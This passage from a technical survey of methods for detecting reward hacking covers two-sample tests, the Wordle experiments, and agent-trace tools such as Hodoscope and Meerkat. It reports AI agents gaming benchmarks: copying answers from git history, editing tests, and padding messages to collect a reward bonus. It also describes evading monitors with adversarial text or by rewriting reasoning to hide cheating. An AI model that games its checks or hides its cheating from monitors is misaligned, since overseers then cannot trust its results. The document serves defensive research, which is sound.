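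The match is also doubtful. Density ratios should average about 1 over the logged games, but the hacker's largest ratio was 64 and its ESS was below 0.005, which implies an average below 0.32. The log therefore contained too little of what the hacker does, and the hacker's measured variance was probably too low. If so, the matched player was closer to the trusted player than the hacker was, and the ESS may have separated the matched player from the hacker by distance after all.

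### Guesses the trusted player almost never makes

The share of unfamiliar guesses looks more promising. A guess is unfamiliar if the trusted player gives the word so little probability that it appears in the log almost only through random exploration, about once in 1,000 guesses. The share was at most 0.05 for the three harmless players in the table whose ESS stayed above zero, 0.12 for the bad player, and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. The improver had the lowest share, 0.01. It played very differently from the trusted player, but mostly by choosing more often among words that were also plausible under the trusted player.

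This measure is an out-of-distribution score based on likelihood, averaged over guesses. It ignores a policy that makes familiar actions more common, like policy A in the coding example, and responds to one that takes up rare actions, like policy B. The author names two kinds of player that could defeat it, and built neither:

- a hacker whose exploit uses only words the trusted player finds plausible;
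- a harmless player that prefers words the trusted player avoids.

The retracted hacker is close to the intended harmless player. Its true score was unchanged, but its share of unfamiliar guesses was 0.12, the same as the bad player's.

If it is left out, the measure ranks all three harmless players below all four harmful ones. A random ordering would do so one time in 35. But the author turned to this measure only after the ESS had failed, and three of the four harmful players learned from the same kind of script. That script avoided words that might be the answer, because a correct guess ends the game and the player can then get no more yellow letters. The trusted player had learned to choose words that could be the answer. The unfamiliar guesses may therefore reflect this exploit more than hacking in general.

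The study has other limits. One person ran it with one small model and one flawed proxy, and the ESS results come from one random seed. Seven initial attempts to produce hackers by RL failed, even after the KL penalty was removed. In one attempt, games grew longer for a while as the model collected yellow letters, but it returned to normal play by the end of training. All the hackers therefore learned by imitation. RL reinforces behavior that the model already produces sometimes, so a hacker trained with RL might make fewer unfamiliar guesses.

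### Discriminators that learn irrelevant details

A classifier can also separate two samples by details irrelevant to the task. Researchers have studied this problem in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations by rewarding it when a discriminator classifies its behavior as the expert's. The discriminator has the same role as the classifier in a classifier two-sample test (C2ST).

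In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, using 100 demonstrations of each task recorded by people operating the arms. A run earned one point for each step at which the task was complete, up to 200. On a task where the arm lifts a red block, a strengthened version of the standard method earned about 165 points. With two other blocks added that the arm could ignore, the same method earned about 30.

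The discriminator had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It scored these demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new ones below 0.5, classifying them as the robot's. When the researchers started the robot's training runs from the block positions in the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart, and the robot learned much better.

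Memorized positions would not cause a false alarm in a properly run C2ST, because the test measures accuracy on held-out data. The classifier would label the held-out demonstrations "robot", and its accuracy would fall to about 50%. The test could then also miss a real difference. To avoid false alarms of this kind, the analyst has to hold out whole demonstrations. If the split is by individual frames, frames from the same demonstration end up in both the training and held-out sets, and the classifier can recognize the held-out ones by their block positions.

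Holding out data does not help when the difference is consistent across the demonstrations. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues gave the gripper a different color in the demonstrations, and the standard method again did worse. A C2ST would detect the color in held-out demonstrations too, and would raise an alarm over a real difference that is irrelevant to the task.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the discriminator can recognize the robot by its clumsy movements. Once the robot moves like the expert, only irrelevant details separate the two, so the discriminator has to rely on them. A robot that copies the demonstrated behavior perfectly could still fail the test. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that a policy rewarded by such a discriminator can converge on states that correspond to no meaningful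 behavior.

Żołna and colleagues' solution uses the first 10 frames of each run, before either the expert or the robot has done much. Anything that distinguishes the expert's early frames from the robot's must be irrelevant to the task, so training penalizes the discriminator whenever it tells them apart better than chance. With this constraint, the robot earned about 180 points on the task with extra blocks. General methods for preventing overfitting were not enough. The 30-point result already included random changes to the images' brightness, cropping and rotation, which did help.

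### Human text and model text

Human demonstrations pose the same problem when used as a reference for language models, because human writing differs from a model's in many ways. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that a reward model can detect machine-written text, because reward models tend to score text from models such as GPT-4 and Claude higher than human text. On creative writing, the score of an unmodified reward model distinguished GPT-4's text from human text with an AUROC of 92.8%. The average over three kinds of text was 79.0%, and it rose to 97.9% after they trained the reward model further for detection.

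Successful training produces outcomes that score higher on the proxy reward than the demonstrations and clearly differ from them in distribution, which is the same pattern a developer might expect from reward hacking. The best evidence that this pattern does not require hacking is OLMo-7B-SFT, which showed it after only supervised fine-tuning and so had never been optimized against a reward it could hack.

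| Detector | Biomedical text | News | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 88.4% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 92.8% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| ReMoDetect | 94.1% | 98.1% | 99.2% |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 98.1% for telling OLMo-7B-SFT's text from human text allows an accuracy of about 93%. A C2ST with that accuracy would need only 10 held-out texts for a power of 84%. A test against human demonstrations would therefore raise an alarm before RL had even started.

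The features that separate human and model text can also depend on the topic. Lee, Tack and Shin tested an older detector trained on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Its AUROC was 99.8% on such answers and 96.7% when Claude 3 wrote the answers. On creative writing by Claude 3, it fell to 24.1%, so the detector usually ranked human text as more machine-like than Claude's.

### Choosing and calibrating the reference

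Using the pre-RL model's outputs as the reference removes most differences between human and machine writing, but not the differences that successful training creates. In the Wordle study, the improver set off the ESS alarm even though it and the trusted player came from the same starting model.

A developer can instead test whether a shift is larger than harmless training usually produces. An ordinary permutation test can't show this, because shuffling the labels simulates two samples from the same distribution. The developer needs a set of training runs known to be harmless, and can then set the alarm threshold at the largest shift among them. Richter and colleagues likewise set their test's tolerance from a change the developer already accepts.

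If a new harmless run is comparable to $k$ earlier ones, the chance that it exceeds all of them is $1/(k+1)$. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires 19 earlier harmless runs. Calibrating on only the drifted player, the proxy-trained player and the improver would give a rate of 25%. An ESS threshold of 0.03, the lowest value among these three, would still have caught every hacker in the study. But another round of training might have reduced the improver's ESS to zero as well.

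For a large model, 19 full training runs would be very expensive. Somebody would also have to check that true reward did not fall in any of them, which requires the kind of evaluation that a shift test is meant to avoid. The next run may also not be comparable to the earlier ones. If it uses more compute or a better method, it could move further from the reference simply because it improves more.

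### Comparing responses to the same prompts

A change in the mix of prompts can shift the distribution of outcomes even if the model has not changed. Suppose a coding model gives plain solutions to 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If half of the tasks are easy, 70% of its solutions are plain. If only a fifth are easy, 58% are plain. With enough data, a test on the solutions alone would raise an alarm.

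A conditional two-sample test checks whether the responses in two samples differ after accounting for their prompts. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) gives two ways to build one. The first tests whether a response helps predict which sample it came from once the prompt is known. The second reweights one sample by the density ratio of the prompts and then runs an ordinary two-sample test. In the coding example, each easy task in the original sample gets a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and each hard task gets 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The weighted share of plain solutions is then 58%, which matches the new sample.

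Both methods need assumptions about the data. Lee, Cha and Kim prove that if the prompts and responses are continuous variables, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible pair of distributions has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real difference, however large. This is because no prompt ever appears twice, so any difference between two responses could come from a small difference between their prompts, unless the analyst assumes, for instance, that similar prompts lead to similar responses. Text is not continuous, but long prompts from real users rarely repeat, so the practical difficulty is similar.

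A developer who controls the prompts can avoid this problem by giving both models the same ones. A permutation test can then swap the two models' responses at random within each prompt, so the mix of prompts can't cause an alarm. For models already in use, the developer may have only logs in which the two models received different prompts, and would need the assumptions.

When testing an agent, it is safe to condition on the task it receives, because the agent doesn't choose the task. But conditioning on every state the agent reaches can hide harm. In the insulin example, a test that conditions on the patient's glucose levels would discard the main evidence of harm.

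### Restricting the features

An analyst can also keep irrelevant details out of the test by choosing what it measures. Richter and colleagues compare only toxicity scores, and the reward model with an information bottleneck compresses responses to the information that predicts human preferences. The first-frame constraint of Żołna and colleagues is more flexible because it uses examples of irrelevant differences instead of a list of relevant features. A version for language models might prevent the classifier from distinguishing a response from a reformatted copy, though this extrapolates from their robot experiments.

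The restriction may also remove the evidence of hacking. One of the reward-hacking Wordle models solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the model it started from, but it took so many turns that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A test that recorded only whether each game was solved would have shown an improvement. Similarly, a classifier that ignores formatting would miss a policy that earns reward by adding headings and bullet points to weak answers.

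Even perfectly chosen features do not prevent false alarms from benign novelty, because a real improvement changes the features that matter most to true reward.

### Testing only for harmful shifts

Another approach is to design a test that ignores harmless shifts. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method for classifiers already in use, such as one that diagnoses heart disease. Detectron looks for other classifiers that are equally good on the old data but give different answers on the new data. If such classifiers exist, the old data do not determine the right answers to the new cases, so the classifier in use may be wrong about those cases.

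1. Start with the classifier in use, its labeled training data and a small unlabeled sample of new cases.
2. Train a copy to keep giving correct answers on the old data while disagreeing with the original on the new cases. Disagreement has so little weight that disagreeing on every new case counts for less than one more correct answer on the old data.
3. Set aside the new cases on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies.
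4. Record the share of new cases on which any copy disagreed.
5. Repeat the process 100 times with fresh cases from the old distribution in place of the new ones. Raise an alarm if the share in step 4 is above the 95th percentile of these results.

The table compares the power of three tests at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Detectron figures are for a version that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are instead of counting disagreements.

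| Data | New cases | C2ST | Kernel test | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 50 | 4% | 5% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 11% | 42% | 97% |
| Heart patients in other databases | 10 | 15% | 9% | 45% |
| Heart patients in other databases | 50 | 98% | 27% | 100% |

Detectron needs far fewer cases than the general-purpose tests to detect a shift, but every shift in the comparison was harmful. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs, for example, and from 93% to 81% on the tissue slides. So the comparison doesn't show whether Detectron also raises an alarm when a shift is harmless. Its calibration guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only when there is no shift.

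How many harmless shifts Detectron flags depends on how flexible its classifiers are. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points that a quadratic curve divides into two classes. Quadratic classifiers that fit the old points can disagree about new points far away, but not about nearby ones. More flexible classifiers can also disagree about nearby points, so Detectron would flag even a small shift. Straight-line classifiers can't disagree about either, so Detectron would miss both the small shift and the large one.

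In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) list Detectron among the methods without a proven guarantee against false alarms from harmless shifts. Their method, D3M, has such a guarantee under certain assumptions about the shift. It samples many versions of the classifier's last layer instead of training new copies, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original. In experiments that included hospital records, they report low false-alarm rates on harmless shifts and competitive power on harmful ones.

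These experiments used ordinary classifiers, so applying the idea to reward models is an inference. A reward model predicts a number, and Ginsberg and colleagues leave such models to future work. But a reward model also predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, which is a classification task. A developer could train copies of the reward model that agree with the human comparisons and disagree as much as possible about the optimized policy's responses.

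The traffic simulator shows why this might work. Ranking ordinary driving by average speed or by short commutes gives similar results, but the rankings differ when cars block the on-ramp. If a policy only made merging smoother, both measures would probably improve. A disagreement test could therefore flag the blocked ramp without also flagging the better driving.

An alarm from such a test would mean that the human comparisons do not determine the reward for the new responses. This can be true of an excellent new solution as well as an exploit, and large reward models may be flexible enough to disagree about almost anything new. The test would also miss errors in the comparisons themselves. If annotators consistently preferred flattering answers, every copy of the reward model that fits their choices would reward flattery, so the test would find no disagreement.

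## Studies of real agent runs

An AI agent that repairs software or runs experiments leaves a log of every command and its result. Developers rarely have human demonstrations in the same form. Small differences also add up over hundreds of commands, so a two-sample test on whole runs would flag almost any change of model. Most studies of real agents therefore use the difference between groups of runs to choose what a person or a language model should read, rather than as a yes-or-no alarm.

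### A map of what agents do

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope for this purpose. It compares single actions, such as opening a file or running a test, because an exploit can be a very small part of a run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 research runs that contain reward hacking, most of it inserted by the researchers. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is a hack.

Hodoscope works in six steps.

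1. A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt tells the model to leave out file names and other details of the task.
2. A second model turns each description into 3,072 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE places all the actions on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar ones close together.
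4. For each group of runs, Hodoscope replaces every action with a small bell-shaped bump and adds up the bumps to estimate the group's density at each point.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups.
6. A person looks at the areas where one group is overrepresented and reads some of the actions there.

With $K$ groups, the density difference for group $g$ at point $p$ is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

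Zhong and colleagues describe this difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. It has no p-value or false-alarm rate. A kernel test such as MMD would provide both, but a reviewer couldn't tell from its single number which actions to read.

Unlike dividing densities, subtracting them gives more weight to policy A's benign change in the coding example than to policy B's edited tests, as total variation distance does. The summaries partly make up for this because actions with nearly identical descriptions land in nearly the same place, so even a small share of actions can form a dense cluster. Suppose 2% of a group's 4,006 actions form a tight cluster. With Hodoscope's rule for the width of the bumps, the cluster adds density at its center equal to about half the peak of a bell-shaped map of all the actions. Five similar actions from a single run would add only about 3% of that peak,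 which a reviewer could easily miss.

### What reviewers found

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three coding benchmarks, with more than 63,000 actions in total. Each investigation took them less than ten minutes and required reading at most 12 actions.

The first benchmark, Commit0, removes most of the code from a real software library, and the agent has to write it again. On the map of 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands such as git log, which shows a project's edit history. The benchmark had a previously unreported flaw. It left the full history in place, so the agent could find and copy the original code.

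OpenHands, which runs a public ranking based partly on Commit0, removed the history and retested the models. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the results shown in the table.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
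| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half of its score and took almost four times as long. Neubig takes the other models' smaller drops as a sign that they also used the history to some degree. The scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks and each of the other models solved two fewer. That difference could partly be chance, since an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time.

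The other two cases involved exploits that were already known. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that nobody can solve as described, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with those on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for changing what a test checks, adding code for special cases, and keeping hidden variables to satisfy a test.

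The third case used SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. The first evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used an outdated setup in which the edit history contained the fixes. Comparing the model's actions with those of four other models revealed a git log cluster of 79 actions, or 2.0% of iQuest's total.

### How much reading the map saves

To measure how much reading Hodoscope saves, Zhong and colleagues used simple rules to mark clear exploits, such as any edit to a test file on an impossible task. Hodoscope then ranked the actions of the group that contained the exploit, starting with the most overrepresented action and then favoring actions that were both overrepresented and far from those already chosen. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first exploit.

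| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density of the target group only, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread evenly over the map, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outliers relative to the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

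Hodoscope reduces the number of actions a reviewer must read to find an exploit by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Exploits made up 17.3% of the target group's actions on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench, so a reviewer reading in random order would expect to read about 6, 89 and 30 actions, respectively, to find one.

On two of the three benchmarks, removing the comparison between groups made almost no difference. The exploits there formed dense clusters within the target group, so a reviewer who started with the densest areas would have found them anyway. The comparison still helped a little on Commit0, where the first 20 actions contained an average of 5.6 exploits with it and 3.7 without it. Only the ImpossibleBench results strongly support comparing groups. Even there, the result without a comparison varied greatly between random halves of the data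 (standard deviation 72).

The outlier method is the closest of these to an out-of-distribution score. It clusters the other groups' actions and ranks each target action by how poorly it fits those clusters. Even after Zhong and colleagues tuned it with the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have, it did worse than random order on SWE-bench. One problem is that it can rank an isolated oddity as highly as an action the agent repeats many times. Hodoscope instead favors regions where the target group's actions are dense and the other groups' actions are sparse.

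These figures probably understate the work in a new investigation. They cover only the group known to contain an exploit, whereas a reviewer who read four actions from each of the 15 models on Commit0 would read 60. They also hold only if the reviewer recognizes an exploit on sight.

### Choosing a comparison group

None of Hodoscope's comparison groups consists of approved demonstrations, so an exploit equally common in every group would not stand out. The problem is smaller when only some groups share the exploit. For example, if four of the 14 other models on Commit0 had used the edit history as often as MiniMax-M2.5, about 71% of the difference would have remained.

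A model that doesn't cheat may be hard to find. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat, and every model hacked at least three tasks. Hacks occurred in 30.5% of attempts at tasks that covered a research pipeline, but in 2.9% of attempts at more specific tasks. A developer could therefore compare a model's behavior on the two types of task.

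That comparison can mislead because tasks also differ for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *Taxi* (2026) measured how similarly agents behaved when they investigated reported security flaws, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of actions. Two models working on the same report had a similarity of 0.58, while one model working on two reports had a similarity of 0.29. Hodoscope's summaries remove some of this variation, but not when different tasks require different kinds of action.

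*Taxi* also shows how little a wrong conclusion can change an agent's behavior. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a report were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, so comparing their commands would show almost no difference, yet one labeled the code vulnerable and the other labeled the report a false alarm. The most unusual runs were mostly harmless. They tended to involve reading test files and configuration, and most ended with the agent correctly dismissing the report because the code was not used in production.

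A reference made of checked runs would be closer to a set of demonstrations. In a talk abstract, Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, describes a detector that learns the usual number, order and variety of tool calls from clean runs of Claude models. On well-defined tasks every alert was correct, though the abstract doesn't report what share of misaligned runs the detector caught. On vague tasks the method failed, and some misaligned runs looked normal until the presenters compared their outputs. A talk abstract is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a vague task allows many reasonable sequences of tool calls.

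### Comparing a policy with its earlier self

Comparing early and late runs from the same training process avoids some of these problems, since the model and the tasks stay the same. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for a language model that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. They analyzed 900 games spread evenly over 25 rounds of training.

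A separate language model read the logs, and a sparse autoencoder split that model's internal activity into about 262,000 features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less common during training, then grouped related ones into descriptions of how play had changed. To check a description, they gave a language model one short sample from early training and one from late training, and measured whether the description helped it tell which came first. The descriptions helped significantly for 26 of 29 groups, compared with 9 of 20 single features.

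The changes that helped most were the model correcting itself mid-thought, adopting a Napoleonic persona, and asking questions to gather intelligence. None of these is reward hacking, and some changes seem to have been improvements. Adding selected descriptions to an untrained agent's instructions raised its game score by 14.2%.

The comparison also exposed a flaw in the reward, which included a small bonus of 0.02 for each message sent during certain phases, presumably to encourage negotiation. The model learned to send duplicate messages, and the duplication spread to its diary entries, which carried no bonus. The model's performance still improved over the run, so the run as a whole would not count as reward hacking if true reward means success at the game. A developer would still want to fix the bonus, but an alarm based only on overall performance would not have revealed the problem.

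Yan and colleagues found that some explanations people considered interesting and helpful may have harmed their understanding of the agent. A person who reviews the output of a comparison can therefore be misled even when the change it describes is real.

### Reading runs in clusters

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had language models make the comparison. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the sessions, working from a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers checked the transcripts.

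Each judge read the transcripts either one at a time or in clusters of five or ten, where it could look for outliers. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% on single transcripts and 63% on clusters. This rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and benign transcripts, rather than the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on TRACE's mix of the two. A judge with no false alarms would score 45% by catching one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about a third.

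Clusters may help because the other transcripts show the judge what ordinary work looks like, or they may simply make the judge more likely to raise an alarm. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most hacks, and it gained 34 points in clusters of ten, more than any other model. An AUROC could distinguish better judgment from a lower threshold, but an F1 score can't.

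Every model also became better at naming the kind of hack as the benign share of a cluster rose from 25% to 90%. At 25%, most of the transcripts are hacks, so cheating looks normal. Hodoscope would have the same problem if its reference group were full of cheating models.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a University of Pennsylvania system that applies the idea to larger collections of runs. Meerkat groups similar runs, and an agent then searches the groups for violations of a rule written in plain language. On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat was only slightly better than judges that read one run at a time. In existing logs from CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times the rate earlier audits had estimated.

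An adversary can also attack the grouping. In a test on coordinated misuse, Stein and colleagues added text to related runs to scatter them across the map. Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01, close to a random ranking. They designed the text with full access to the model that placed runs on the map, so an ordinary agent would be unlikely to find it by accident. Training a policy against such a monitor could still push the policy toward producing similar text.

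### Judges that read one run at a time

The most common alternative is to ask a language model how likely a single transcript is to contain reward hacking. *RH-Detect* tested six models this way on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had 0.817.

Long agent runs were harder to judge. Two of the datasets, TRACE and MALT, consist of sessions in which an agent uses tools over many turns. On these, the four strongest models that judged all six datasets had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, and their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. Length may not be the reason, since the datasets differ in several ways. *RH-Detect* also left out transcripts above 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of MALT's 572 runs. The research runs in *Aligning Autoresearch* have a median length of over a million characters, far beyond that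 limit.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge relies on what the agent writes about its own plans. They told agents to look for ways to pass tasks without solving them and collected 3,632 successful hacks of 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then scored three versions of each run, along with 2,352 ordinary runs.

| What the judge sees of the hacked run | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
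|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to hide the cheating, and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

Although the drop in AUC (another name for AUROC) is small, the judge catches far fewer hacks at a practical threshold when it can't see the reasoning. Suppose 34 of 1,000 runs are hacks, roughly the rate that Meerkat found on CyBench. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 48 ordinary runs. It would catch 28 hacks if it could see the reasoning, but only 15 from the actions alone.

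The ordinary runs had the same scores in all three comparisons, so Bercovich and colleagues apparently did not remove the reasoning from them. The last row therefore compares hacks without reasoning to ordinary runs with it, and the result might change if the reasoning were removed from both. The agents had also been told to cheat, so they may have discussed cheating more openly in their original reasoning than unprompted agents would.

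### Why the scores can't be ranked

Deshpande and colleagues' 63% and the AUROC of 0.96 come from studies that measured different things on different data, so comparing them doesn't show that single-transcript judges perform better.

| Study | Where the hacks came from | Share of hacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Agents working on benchmarks | 1–17% of the target group's actions | First exploit after reading 1–4 actions |
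| Deshpande and colleagues | A model writing transcripts to order | 52% of transcripts | Macro F1 of 45% alone, 63% in clusters |
| *RH-Detect* | Six datasets, mostly models prompted to hack | 51% of examples | AUROC of 0.82–0.96 |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Agents told to look for exploits | 61% of runs | AUC of 0.97, or 0.92 from actions only |

Judges read TRACE's transcripts one at a time in both *RH-Detect* and Deshpande and colleagues' first condition, but the results are hard to reconcile. In Deshpande and colleagues' study, the best judge did no better than guessing. In *RH-Detect*, Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 80% of TRACE and MALT together, and it would have been right on 64% of TRACE even if all its mistakes had been on that dataset. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may matter as much as whether the judge sees a cluster.

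These results also don't measure how often a comparison between real groups would send a reviewer to harmless behavior. Zhong and colleagues chose not to report precision because Hodoscope produces candidates for review, not verdicts. Measuring how often it gives false leads would require groups that are known to be harmless but differ from the reference as much as the reward-hacking groups do, like the matched player in the Wordle study.

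### Exploits that nobody has described

Judges and searches such as Meerkat start from a description of what counts as cheating. The description can be a general rule, but the judge must still recognize when a particular action breaks it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a git log command that an agent had used to get the answer on SWE-bench. Claude called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the exploit, Claude recognized the same action as a problem.

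Claude's first answer was reasonable, since programmers run git log all the time. The command was suspicious because one model used it much more than others did, which a judge that reads a single run can't see. A comparison between groups can flag the command before anybody knows why it matters. But a judge can recognize a familiar exploit even if every model uses it, or if it appears in only one run, which is too rare for a comparison to detect.

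The two methods can also work in sequence. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's map of ImpossibleBench and added them to the instructions for four judges. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1, and barely changed for GPT-5.4-nano. For the strongest judge, GPT-5.4-mini with extended reasoning, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the share of hacks detected at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have focused the judge on those particular tricks, so that it missed others.

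After a reviewer confirmed what the git log cluster on Commit0 meant, OpenHands changed the setup to copy each project without its history. This closed the loophole for every model, so a better judge was unnecessary.
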